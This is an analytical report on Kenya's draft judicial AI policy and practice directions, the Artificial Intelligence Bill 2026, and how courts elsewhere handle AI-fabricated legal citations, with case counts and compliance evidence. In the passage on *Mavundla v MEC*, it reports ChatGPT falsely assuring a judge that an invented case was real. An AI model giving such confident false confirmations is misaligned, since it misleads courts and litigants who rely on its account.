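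There are good arguments for this arrangement, since the committee already knows the case management system that new tools must connect to, and a Judiciary with a third of its posts empty would struggle to staff another body. But Lenaola, who chairs the committee, has also been the public face of the new tools, so an outside check on high-risk systems would be more convincing. The Judiciary could ask the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, to review the assessments of these systems, and could publish them with any sensitive details removed. The draft mentions independent audits but not who would commission them, and it does not require the Judiciary to publish assessments or the risk register.

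The draft is also inconsistent about who must approve a tool. The main text requires the committee's approval. The assessment form instead lists the Chief Justice, the ICT Directorate, the data protection officer and the registry lead as approvers. For high-risk tools, the risk table adds the Judicial Service Commission or Chief Registrar. Perhaps a high-risk tool would need all of these approvals, but the draft does not set an order for them or explain what happens if the approvers disagree.

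Enforcement against individuals would rely largely on their own declarations. Officers would confirm that a task was not sensitive, declare that they had entered no case files, and sign a compliance checklist. The Judiciary would add random checks, access logs and an "audit trail" of how a judge drafted a judgment. None of these would reliably catch a magistrate who photographs a pleading and gives it to a chatbot on a personal phone. An anonymous annual survey would probably reveal more about such use than the logs.

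The audit trail could threaten judicial independence. A judge's early drafts may show that she changed her mind or nearly decided the other way, and the draft policy does not specify who could inspect them. If the inspectors answered to court administrators, judges might reasonably worry that their reasoning would be scrutinized along with their use of AI. The Judiciary could limit inspection to cases with specific evidence of misuse and have another judge carry it out.

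The draft contains no penalties. The Judicial Service Commission already handles disciplinary cases against judges, judicial officers and staff, so it could presumably deal with serious breaches. Suppliers would be easier to control, because the Judiciary could write the requirements into their contracts and end the contract of any supplier that broke them.

The draft also does not mention the Fact-Check Unit that the Judiciary promised the Open Government Partnership. It gives litigants no clear right to learn that a court used AI in their case. It states that courts should disclose their use of AI and suggests public notices, but the assessment form asks only whether litigants receive notice. But a litigant in person would have to disclose any use of AI in preparing a document. The Judiciary should accept a similar duty, at least when a high-risk tool has contributed to a decision.

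### The features that appear only in a press report

Besides the verification certificate and help desks, Ngugi reports a plan to link the Judiciary, police, prosecutors and prisons in a single digital system. Ngugi also describes risk classes that differ from those in the published draft, with tools for bail assessment or predictive sentencing at the top, legal research in the middle, and scheduling and transcription at the bottom. In the published draft, scheduling is medium-risk, and a research tool that helps interpret the law would be high-risk.

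No public version of the draft contains these features. The policy passages that Muthoni quoted on 28 May from documents circulated to advocates match the published text, so advocates were probably commenting on this version or one very close to it. Ngugi may still have seen an earlier one.

Some of the differences may arise because Ngugi combined the draft with what officials had announced elsewhere. Koome had announced the Huduma Centre help desks in August 2025, as part of the Judiciary's wider digital plans. Lenaola described the linked justice system in his summit speech, and it has since become part of a separate policy. Koome launched that policy, the Justice Sector ICT Policy and Action Plan, in July 2026 to help agencies share information securely, allAfrica reported. The courts' case tracking system can already receive charge sheets and criminal case files electronically from the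 prosecutors' system, Uadilifu.

That explanation does not account for the certificate or the risk classes, which are so specific that they may have come from an earlier draft. If they did, the Judiciary later dropped the certificate and tightened the controls on research and scheduling tools. Dropping the certificate would make sense, because a policy for the courts' own staff was the wrong place to regulate advocates.

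The draft requires the Judiciary to keep full control of its AI systems and their data so that outsiders cannot interfere with them. If a court tool used police or prosecution records from a linked system to schedule a trial or summarise a case, those agencies could influence its output through the records they supplied, even without access to the software. The impact assessment form includes questions about where a tool's data comes from and which other systems it connects to, so the committee would have a chance to notice the problem before approving the tool.

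## Response in Kenya and the status of the drafts, June to December 2026

Both documents apparently remained drafts in early December 2026. The Judiciary had announced no final version of either, and no news report described either as revised, adopted or in force. The latest evidence is a list of ten news items from the Judiciary, none of which concerns rules on AI. The newest, dated 20 November, covers Chief Justice Koome's presentation of the annual report.

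The Judiciary's website is incomplete, however. Another of its news lists covers March to September 2026 and includes a judges' book fair on 8 May, but not the release of the draft policy a week later. The list of documents available for download on 29 July also omits the drafts, although it includes internal policies on sexual harassment and diversity. The Judiciary could therefore have signed an AI policy without publicising it. It would have more reason to publicise the directions, because advocates cannot follow rules they have not seen. Chief Justices usually publish such directions in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, so a notice there would show that they had been issued.

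Koome also did not announce the AI policy when she launched five other documents on 27 July, at a meeting in Mombasa of the council that coordinates the courts, police, prosecutors and prisons. The five were the sector-wide ICT policy, procedures for handling sexual violence, guidelines and a study on people-centred justice, and procedures for outreach programmes, according to allAfrica. Koome spoke at length about digital reform. Her omission of the AI drafts is only modest evidence of their status, because the council's documents cover several agencies and the AI policy covers only the courts.

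Under its commitment to the Open Government Partnership, the Judiciary has until June 2027 to bring the policy into force. The draft's five-step plan puts oversight and training first and pilots fourth, but the Judiciary is already piloting transcription and legal research tools.

### The steps still to come

The two drafts need different approvals. Under the Judiciary of Kenya's draft policy, the Chief Justice and the Judicial Service Commission are responsible for "policy approval". The AI Governance Committee would also have power to approve AI policies, so Lenaola's committee would probably endorse the text before sending it to the Chief Justice and the Commission. The Chief Justice would have to consult the Rules Committee on the directions if she relied on the Civil Procedure Act to issue them.

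No public account of the validation meeting has appeared, so it is unclear who attended, whether they asked for changes, or whether the Judiciary made any. No later version of the policy is public.

The draft policy calls for the LSK and the court users committees, local bodies in which judges meet the people who use their courts, to help write the directions. Koome met advocates and committee members in Bungoma and Kakamega during 2026. The Judiciary's short summaries of those meetings mention sexual violence and corruption but not AI. The Judiciary may have consulted the committees separately. If it did not, it missed an easy way to ask registry staff and litigants whether they could understand the disclosure form.

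The directions bind nobody until the Chief Justice issues them, so an advocate who files accurate submissions without disclosing the use of a chatbot does not yet breach them. Litigants in person face more risk if they read about the Annex B disclosure form and choose to disclose that they used AI, because a draft gives them no protection and the judge may agree with Chigiti that AI-drafted pleadings are illegal. An interim announcement that nobody will lose a case merely for disclosing AI use would reduce this risk.

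### How the profession responded

The LSK asked its members for comments in May and said it supported the consultation. It does not appear to have published its own submission or a summary of members' comments. Its other statements show strong interest in AI but do not make clear what it thinks of the two drafts.

People Daily's *LSK rolls out AI and legal technology reforms* reports that the society was forming an ICT and AI Committee to guide adoption and train lawyers across the country. LSK President Charles Kanjama hoped advocates would automate their practices and become "early adopters" of AI. The article is undated, but it mentions a ceremony for the late Judge Fred Ochieng that took place around the first week of May. The society probably announced the committee before the drafts came out, but the committee would be well placed to write a response to them.

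The LSK was also preparing practice notices to guide lawyers on procedure, including certificates of urgency, which advocates use to ask for a quick hearing. It could issue a similar notice on AI without waiting for the Judiciary. A one-page notice telling advocates to open every authority they cite on Kenya Law, keep client information out of public chatbots and correct errors promptly would mostly restate their existing duties. Advocates could start using it immediately, but it would not bind people who represent themselves.

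In August 2026 the Law Society of Kenya (LSK) made AI the main theme of its annual conference in Diani. Chief executive Florence Muturi wrote in her introduction to the conference edition of the society's *The Advocate Magazine* (2026) that AI could make research, drafting and dealing with clients more efficient, but raised questions of ethics, privacy and accountability. The issue contains about twenty articles on AI, including "Ghost Citations" and "AI Hallucination vs. Human Limitation".

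Most of the contributors discussed in connection with the draft directions want advocates to take responsibility for AI output, and none proposes banning the tools. Their position is closer to the draft directions than to Chigiti's ruling. But conference magazines tend to attract writers already interested in the subject, so these articles are poor evidence of what the LSK's 27,000 advocates think.

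The consultation also coincided with a dispute between the LSK and the Judiciary. On 31 July the society's leaders met the Judicial Service Commission for five hours to discuss judges' accountability. In a post reproduced by the LSK, Kanjama complained that the commission summarily dismissed many complaints against judges. He defended a boycott of judges who obtain court orders to shield themselves from accountability. The Judiciary had already published a statement on the proposed boycott.

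The dispute could affect how advocates receive the AI drafts, though there is no evidence that it delayed them. The directions would have judges police advocates' use of AI, while the draft policy relies heavily on judges to declare their own use. Advocates who already think judges escape scrutiny may object to this difference. Requiring judges to disclose their use of AI would partly answer that objection.

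### The case for stricter rules and for lighter ones

The Africa Judges and Jurists Forum's article on India and Kenya recommends disclosure requirements, audits, clear lines of accountability and strong human verification. It offers lessons to courts across Africa and is not a formal response to the Kenyan consultation.

The forum would restrict judges' use of AI more than the Judiciary would. It argues that AI should never influence judicial reasoning or the interpretation of facts. The draft policy allows tools that help with legal interpretation and evidence if the judge verifies the output. Taken literally, the forum's principle would rule out even a good research tool, because a relevant case found with it would influence the judge.

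The main argument for stricter rules on filings is that an advocate who skips a quick check of her citations leaves her opponent and the judge with a longer search. Existing duties are usually enforced only after someone has noticed an error and complained. A compulsory list of linked authorities would prompt advocates to check before filing.

Judges' workload strengthens this argument. The courts resolved 576,702 cases in the year to June 2026, according to the Judiciary of Kenya, so judges and magistrates have little time to search for authorities that may not exist. Many are also new to the job. The Judiciary reported that 99 magistrates, who also hear small claims, were sworn in in March, and 24 High Court judges in May. A standard list of authorities would help them more than a general reminder that lawyers must be honest.

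The case for lighter rules starts from the same existing duties. CIPIT argues that a lawyer must review AI output just as she reviews a paralegal's work. On this view, courts need not ask whether a paralegal or AI prepared a draft, because the lawyer is responsible for it either way. The comparison works well for responsibility but less well for checking, because a paralegal can tell the lawyer where she found a case more reliably than an AI tool can.

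CIPIT is particularly concerned about people who cannot afford an advocate. Citing the legal scholar David Engstrom's idea that procedural rules should be guardrails, not barriers, it objects that striking out a document because of the tool used gives the litigant no chance to correct it. A strict disclosure rule could have the same effect. A tenant who forgets the disclosure form might lose an accurate claim, while a large firm would have a clerk to complete it. Too few fabricated authorities are known in Kenya to justify much extra paperwork in every case.

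These positions partly overlap. CIPIT also supports mandatory human oversight and safeguards that can detect false output, and it would be stricter on client information than the published extracts of the directions. It lists privacy, confidentiality, accountability and supervision as the starting points for regulation, and argues that privacy and confidentiality require informed consent. An advocate would therefore have to ask the shopkeeper before giving her story to a chatbot.

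The main disagreement is over what should happen when someone files accurate papers but breaks a rule about how they prepared them. The lighter approach is more persuasive in that case, because correcting the form would cure any harm to the other side. The stricter approach is more persuasive when a cited authority is fabricated, whether by a chatbot or a person. The Judiciary could accommodate both approaches by requiring everyone to verify their authorities and allowing litigants to correct a missing disclosure.

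### Court rulings since May

Kenyan news outlets do not appear to have reported any new ruling on fabricated authorities or AI-drafted papers between June and early December 2026, or any judge relying on either draft. Such rulings may still exist, because reporters read few of the High Court's judgments and a judge may deal with a false citation in one paragraph of a long judgment about land or debt. A search of Kenya Law for "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "fictitious" would be a better test than news coverage.

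A judge could not penalise anyone under the draft directions because the Chief Justice has not issued them, but the drafts might help someone arguing against Chigiti's ruling. CIPIT already cites the directions as a sign that the Judiciary is moving towards disclosure rather than rejection. A litigant in person could make the same point in court, and a judge might find it helpful background but would still have to decide the legal question from the Civil Procedure Rules, which an unsigned draft cannot change.

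### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Parliament could also change the position of the courts through the Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in June 2026, which would regulate AI across the economy. *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, an alert from the accounting firm EY dated 17 June 2026, describes the bill's main provisions.

The Bill would create an independent Artificial Intelligence Commissioner to assess risks, audit systems and monitor them after release. EY writes that the commissioner would also enforce the Data Protection Act, but it probably meant the AI law, since Kenya already has a Data Protection Commissioner. That commissioner's office would have a seat on a committee advising the AI Commissioner. EY lists government bodies, scientists, business and civil society among the committee's members, but does not name the Judiciary or the LSK.

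The Bill defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or the welfare of society. A Cabinet Secretary, the Kenyan equivalent of a minister, would set the detailed categories in regulations, on the commissioner's recommendation. EY expects the regulations to cover AI in critical sectors such as health, finance, employment, security and public administration.

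That list does not name courts. Registry work such as scheduling looks like public administration, but deciding a case does not. A tool that helps a judge assess evidence would still fit the general definition, because it could affect the right to a fair hearing.

The table compares the requirements for court systems in the draft policy with those in the Bill as EY describes it.

| Matter | Draft policy | Artificial Intelligence Bill |
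|---|---|---|
| Who classifies a tool | The Judiciary, using three named classes | The AI Commissioner, with details left to regulations |
| Assessment before use | Judicial AI Impact Assessment for every tool | Risk and human rights assessments for high-risk tools |
| Records | Logs and a risk register, with no fixed period for keeping them | Data inputs, outputs and performance records for at least five years |
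| Notice to people affected | Public notices suggested, but no clear right for litigants | Disclosure of the tool's purpose, limits and degree of automation |
| Regular reporting | Reports to the Judiciary's own committee | Annual compliance reports for high-risk tools |

The Judiciary could probably use one form for all the assessments, because its own form already covers fundamental rights, bias and human oversight. Record-keeping would be harder, because five years of inputs to a transcription tool could include recordings of children, victims of violence and witnesses who fear reprisals. The Judiciary would have to keep that material on secure servers, preferably its own, and closely control access to it.

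Litigants would gain most from the disclosure rules. Section 28 of the Bill would require providers and deployers to tell affected people how an AI system works and how much a human is involved. Where an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, they would also have to respect people's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. If section 28 applied to courts, a party could learn that software had transcribed her evidence or placed her case in a queue.

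The Bill would matter less for advocates. Its heaviest duties fall on those who provide or deploy high-risk systems, so it might cover a company selling legal research software. Whether it would cover an advocate using an ordinary chatbot depends on how the final law defines a deployer and whether the regulations treat legal work as high-risk. Even then, a court could not tell from an assessment of the chatbot whether *Otieno v Baraka Traders* exists, so the courts would still need their own rule requiring advocates to check citations.

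Two of the Bill's narrower provisions could affect lawyers more directly. One would set consent and labelling requirements for AI that generates or alters images, voices or a person's likeness, which could affect a video reconstruction shown in court. The other would require an assessment and steps such as retraining where AI is likely to affect jobs. A law firm replacing its research clerks with AI might have to comply, as might the Judiciary if it used AI instead of filling vacant posts.

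### Who would supervise the courts' AI

If Parliament passed the Bill in this form, it would take precedence over the draft policy and practice directions. The Judiciary could set stricter rules for its own tools but could not avoid the Act by classifying a tool as low-risk. The public chatbot is the most likely source of conflict, because the draft policy places it in the lowest class and the commissioner could reasonably treat it as high-risk.

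Article 160 of the Constitution limits how far such supervision could go, because it protects judges from outside control when they exercise judicial authority. Auditing a transcription tool's error rate would not threaten that independence, but inspecting the questions a judge had asked a research tool before deciding a case against the government might well threaten it, especially if ministers' regulations determined what the inspectors could demand.

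Parliament could deal with this by applying the Bill's standards to court systems but leaving supervision of judges' own use of AI to a body within the Judiciary. The commissioner could still inspect the software, its security and its test results. The arrangement would be more credible if the ICMS Committee did not have to assess tools it had approved.

These points can still be raised if the Bill is at an early stage. In June, EY described it as published and discussed what would follow "if enacted". On 7 July, Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* that the government was building its AI policy through a dedicated Bill and tighter cybercrime law. Neither source reports a vote, and the Bill's progress since then is unclear.

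The government was also still consulting on a broader national policy, the draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. allAfrica reported on 28 July that ICT Cabinet Secretary William Kabogo had invited the public to comment and said their ideas would influence how Kenya governs AI. This consultation, which is separate from the Judiciary's, gave judges and advocates a chance to argue that a future AI regulator should audit court software but not supervise judges.

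## Rules other courts have made and the evidence on whether they work

Courts in other countries have tried three approaches to false citations. Some require people to disclose any AI they used to prepare a document, some require this only when a judge asks, and others require references to be accurate, however they were found. Kenya's draft directions most resemble Jamaica's rules, which require disclosure whenever AI is used.

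### Disclosure with every document

Since 17 September 2025, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare part of a document for Jamaica's Supreme Court has had to include a declaration, using the form in the court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2025). The signatory names the tool and its version, identifies the portions it helped to write, and confirms that they have independently verified everything in those portions. Lawyers and people representing themselves use the same form.

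The confirmation makes this more useful than disclosure alone, and resembles the "certificate of human verification" that Ngugi described in Kenya. Annex B to Kenya's draft directions may contain something similar.

Jamaica also forbids using generative AI to draft or alter affidavits and witness statements that should reflect a person's own knowledge, and it requires the court's permission to create or modify other evidence with AI. The published extracts of Kenya's directions contain no such ban, so an advocate could apparently use a chatbot to reword a witness statement as long as she disclosed it and reviewed the result.

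Jamaica's penalties are less carefully written. One provision lists sanctions for false information "generated by GenAI", so a lawyer might escape it by claiming that a person invented the case. The court can also treat any breach of the direction as contempt or refer a lawyer for discipline, but most of the duties apply only to documents prepared with AI.

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published on 3 June with 17 days for comment, would also require a declaration or certificate with every AI-assisted filing. The judge could ask which system the party had used, how much it had contributed and how the party had checked its output. The draft would not allow anyone to defend a false document by blaming the software.

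India's draft goes further than Jamaica's rules by prohibiting anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing it and verifying it through a "designated centralised mechanism". A new AI Content Verification Authority would oversee the standards and tools. The draft does not specify whether the authority would check every filing or only set standards. Given India's backlog, checking every filing would be practical only if software did nearly all the work. The draft also puts the disclosure and verification duty in its definition of generative AI, an odd place for something so important, since many lawyers will never read the definition.

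Trinidad and Tobago also made disclosure compulsory, in a direction that took effect on 8 July 2026, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian.

### Disclosure when the court asks

The Caribbean Court of Justice, the final court of appeal for several countries in the region, issued its direction, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Court Proceedings*, on 14 February 2025. The direction lets lawyers and litigants in person use AI to draft submissions without announcing it, but they must check the output against statutes, case law or other authoritative texts. If the court asks, they must disclose whether they used AI, and they should be ready to identify the passages it influenced and explain how they checked them.

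This spares judges thousands of routine declarations and lets them concentrate on documents that look wrong. But a judge has to become suspicious first, and a well-written submission with five plausible citations may not arouse suspicion.

The court's ban on AI in witness evidence is stricter than Jamaica's because it expressly covers rephrasing. Its confidentiality rule is badly worded. It requires people to keep private information out of "open source" tools, when the court presumably meant public tools. An open-source model running on a law firm's own computer can be safer than a public chatbot whose code is secret.

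Ireland considered compulsory disclosure and then rejected it. In *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026), the Court of Appeal refused to strike out a defamation claim, partly because the defendant had relied on AI-generated material that cited non-existent authorities. The court also issued guidelines, which a commentary on Mondaq read as requiring lawyers and litigants in person to disclose AI research. The High Court's July direction adopted most of the guidelines but required disclosure only when a judge directs it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026). The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that this direction and a companion one for the Court of Appeal came into force on 1 September.

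Three features of the High Court's direction would be useful in Kenya:

- A person cannot verify AI output by asking the same tool or another one. The original judgment has to be opened, although it may be stored inside a research product that uses AI.
- A witness must declare in an affidavit that generative AI did not produce or reword the substance of the evidence. Spell-checking and formatting are allowed.
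- A party who suspects an error in the other side's document should raise it with them before going to the judge. Parties who find errors in their own documents must tell everyone promptly, supply a corrected version with the changes marked, and normally pay the costs.

In *Mavundla v MEC* in January 2025, a South African judge showed why the first of these is needed. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that lawyers had cited nine cases, only two of which existed. When Judge Bezuidenhout asked ChatGPT about one of the others, it falsely answered that the case was real and relevant.

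England may end up with even lighter rules than Ireland. McCann FitzGerald reports that a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, found a strong consensus in June 2026 that existing professional duties were sufficient. The group's final report was due late that year. New Zealand and Singapore also require disclosure only on request, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

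### Accurate references, whatever the tool

A week after Jamaica's direction, the chief justice of Queensland, Australia, issued one that does not require disclosure of AI use. The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025) requires written submissions to end with the name of the person responsible for them, and if that person is a lawyer, the firm's name is not enough. By allowing their name to appear, lawyers tell the court that they have verified the accuracy and relevance of every reference. A barrister who argues the case also becomes responsible for the written submissions, even if someone else wrote them.

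Lawyers who cite a non-existent case may have to explain why they should not pay the costs personally, and the court may refer them to the Legal Services Commissioner. The penalty therefore falls on the lawyer, whereas in Wambugu and Mwangi it fell on the client.

Queensland's rule also covers false citations that a lawyer copied from a colleague, which Kenya's draft may not cover. In *Mavundla*, the trainee who did the research denied using ChatGPT. Judges can waste a lot of time on such a dispute if the penalty depends on whether someone used AI.

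Litigants in person in Queensland have a lighter duty. They must "endeavour" to make their references accurate, and the direction lists free databases they can check. If they cite a non-existent case, the court may adjourn the hearing and order them to pay costs. Hearsay (2025) reports that New South Wales imposes the same duties on litigants in person as on lawyers. Queensland's version seems the better model for Kenya, where a tenant without a lawyer can reasonably be expected to search Kenya Law for a case name but may not be able to tell whether an old judgment is still good law.

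Ontario introduced AI directions for civil and family cases on 13 November 2025, according to Ontario Courts' *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the March 2026 version of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's civil direction, lawyers and litigants must verify AI-generated references against authoritative sources. They must also link each authority to a free public website, if one carries it, and link each citation to the relevant paragraph so that readers can check them.

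A separate provision in Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signed certificate that the signer is satisfied every cited authority is authentic. The only signers it mentions are the party's lawyer and anyone the lawyer has authorised. The certificate would not stop a lawyer from citing a real case for a point it does not support, but the paragraph link would help the judge notice. Kenya's Rules Committee could add a similar requirement to the Civil Procedure Rules, which would avoid the doubt about whether a practice direction can create the duty.

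Some American rule-makers are taking a similar approach. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that another state has amended its court rules in a similar way.

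| Place | Duty to disclose AI | Duty to verify | Litigants in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Always, with a declaration | Everything in the AI-assisted portions | Same as lawyers |
| India (draft) | Always, with a declaration or certificate | Central mechanism; filer bears full responsibility | Same as lawyers |
| Caribbean Court of Justice | When the court asks | All AI output | Responsible for checking |
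| Ireland | When the court directs; experts always | All AI output, under human control | Same as lawyers |
| Queensland | None | Every reference in submissions | Must endeavour to be accurate |
| Ontario | None in the AI section | Every authority, with links | Must verify; certificate provision mentions only lawyers |
| Kenya (draft) | Always | Authorities found with AI | Disclosure only, in the published wording |

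Kenya's draft shares the main feature of Jamaica's rules, a duty to disclose any use of AI in any document. It is weaker than Jamaica's because it places no published duty to verify on litigants in person. Its ban on filing wholly AI-generated documents without meaningful human review roughly matches Jamaica's requirement to review, verify and approve anything that AI helped to write.

### How many cases courts have found

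*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, made the problem of fake citations widely known. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely cited count. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated content, usually citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Commit or Abstain?*, also from October, gives a slightly later total of 2,203 from a public tracker that is almost certainly the same database. Courts decided 1,264 of those cases in 2026.

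The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, or 68%. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, with one entry in both groups. The rest involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Vaquill does not give the same breakdown worldwide.

Litigants in person therefore make up nearly three-fifths of the American entries. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests software for detecting false legal citations, cites American rulings that explain why: these litigants have the most to gain from AI, but they lack commercial legal databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. If the Kenyan pattern is at all similar, a rule that only requires them to disclose their use of AI would not address the largest source of false citations.

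Vaquill does not report how many entries come from Kenya, though readers can filter the database by country. Justice Magare's ruling in Wambugu and Mwangi appears to meet Charlotin's definition. The rulings against Savla are harder to classify because the judges identified no invented authority. They could still appear in the database, since Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Anyone comparing the database with the seven incidents reported in Kenya would need to check whether they do.

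The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge dealt with orally or in a passing remark. It includes warnings as well as penalties. American decisions may also dominate partly because they are easy to search and many people are looking for them. Above all, the database does not show what share of filings contain false citations, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that caused no trouble.

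The American entries support Queensland's approach of making lawyers check everything, because courts usually cannot tell which software produced a false case. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. A rule that targeted only public chatbots would miss those products.

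### More false citations or better detection

Charlotin's count of AI hallucination cases rose from 149 to 690 between 9 June and 16 December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) questions whether people were just getting better at finding cases, because they had not also found many more from 2023 and 2024.

The argument has some force, but lawyers and judges mostly check citations while a case is in progress. A fake citation that nobody questioned in 2023 is probably still in a closed file that nobody has reason to reopen. Better checking in 2025 would therefore uncover more fake citations in recent cases, but not many in old ones.

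Better collection explains some of the growth. The October total of 2,203 includes 939 cases from before 2026, but the database contained only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 250 of the older cases after that, and courts could have decided only some of those in the last two weeks of December.

The database has also grown more steadily than headlines about a flood suggest. It gained nearly three cases a day in the second half of 2025. The rate then rose to about five a day up to 17 May 2026, when the database listed 1,455 cases, and stayed at about that level until October. This rate depends partly on how much time Charlotin has to add cases, so it is an imperfect guide to what is happening in court.

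Even so, better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Judges already knew about the problem in 2024, and far more lawyers have started using AI since then. The number of false citations has very probably risen, though by less than the raw count suggests. Researchers could measure the increase by taking a random sample of filings from each year and checking every citation in the same way.

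### Whether people comply with disclosure rules

The best evidence on compliance comes from Canada, and it is discouraging for Kenya's draft. In late 2023, the Federal Court of Canada told litigants to declare AI-generated content in their submissions, and it updated the requirement in May 2024. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said that "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had disclosed AI use, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

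Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* reports that Crampton contrasted this with legal conferences where more than half the audience raise their hands when asked who uses AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people who attend such sessions may be keener on AI than most lawyers, and some will use it only for emails or for research that leaves no generated text in the filing. Many of the 28,000 filings were probably short or routine. But even if only 1% contained AI-generated text, there should have been about 280 declarations.

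Requiring a declaration did not keep invented cases out of the court either. Canadian Lawyer reports that Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found that a litigant named Arora had cited at least two cases that do not exist. Ring concluded that AI was the only logical explanation and pointed to the court's rule that the declaration must appear in a document's first paragraph.

Crampton has warned that the court will not hesitate to make lawyers pay costs for undisclosed use of AI. This might improve compliance, but the court would first have to discover the use, which is unlikely if the lawyer has checked the AI draft carefully. The lawyers most at risk of punishment would be those who also filed a false citation, and judges can already punish them for that.

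Hardly any Canadian lawyers disclosed their use of AI, even though disclosure carries little risk for them. Honest declarations will probably be even rarer in Kenya as long as Justice Chigiti's ruling gives litigants a reason to hide their use of it.

### Whether rules and penalties reduce false citations

No known study compares the number of false citations before and after a court adopted any of these rules. Most of the rules are too recent for a good study. Ireland's had been in force for three months by early December 2026, and India's were still a draft when last published.

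The United States also lacks data, although judges there have issued disclosure orders since 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that nobody can tell whether these orders or larger penalties deter false citations, because the courts do not report sanctions centrally. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) is more confident that the present mixture of orders and penalties has done little. This may be right, but the continuing cases do not prove it, because AI use has grown so quickly that the number of cases could have risen even if the rules prevented many errors.

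The same difficulty affects the evidence on penalties, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana found that earlier, lighter penalties had not deterred lawyers, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*. Courts have since imposed tougher ones. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order for an attorney to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees. It still counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, so penalties have clearly not ended the problem.

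Large penalties also remain unusual. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 entries listed a monetary amount above one dollar, and the median was $3,000. Lawyers who read about a six-figure order may not realise how rare it is, which would make it a stronger deterrent. But a lawyer who trusts a research tool does not think the warning applies to her, so penalties can help only if they persuade lawyers like her to check its output.

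Courts have been more consistent in rewarding honesty once someone spots an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar comment in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June, when it suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and required the firm to file certifications for two years. This is a sensible use of compulsory certification because it applies only to people who have already shown they need supervision.

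*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill also describes, shows that a proper correction involves more than deleting false cases from a document. Lawyers deleted them but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a cover-up.

### Automatic checks at filing

Checking citations before the judge reads a document would make courts much less dependent on filers' honesty and on penalties. One proposal, in another National Law Review article, is to require every electronic filing to link its citations to an authoritative source. Ontario already requires links where a free public source exists. There appears to be no published evidence yet on whether the links have reduced false citations there, but they should at least make false citations quicker to find.

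Software could then test the links. When an advocate in Kenya files electronically, a program could look up each neutral citation on Kenya Law and compare the parties' names with the record. It would find that number 19318 belongs to *Savla* and flag the reference to *Otieno*. The program should warn the advocate and registry staff rather than reject the document automatically, because some genuine cases have no neutral citation.

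The program would have to match the number and the names together, because judges often quote the name of an invented case when they condemn it, so a simple text search may find that name in a real judgment. Judges and opposing advocates would still have to look for real cases cited for the wrong point, but they would have more time for this if software had already removed the cases that do not exist.

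The Judiciary could test whether linked citations work before requiring them everywhere, by introducing them at a few court stations, leaving similar stations as they are, and checking a random sample of filings from both groups. The Fact-Check Unit it promised the Open Government Partnership would be well suited to checking the filings. Even a few hundred filings would provide better evidence on the effect of such a rule than any court has published.

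### False citations in a South African judgment

These duties on lawyers would not help if the judge introduced the false citation. That appears to have happened in a Johannesburg dispute between separated parents over where their children should go to school. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that an acting judge's judgment contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. The father's lawyers noticed the errors while preparing an appeal, and a senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed them.

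Some citations gave the right case name with the wrong reference, and others gave the right reference with words the judgment did not contain. One cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, did not exist. Judge Ingrid Opperman, one of three judges who heard the appeal, wrote that an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation. She made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to respond.

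The three judges dismissed the appeal because they thought the acting judge had reached the right result, even though the decision relied partly on law that did not exist. Opperman said she would have found a breach of the father's rights if she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision.

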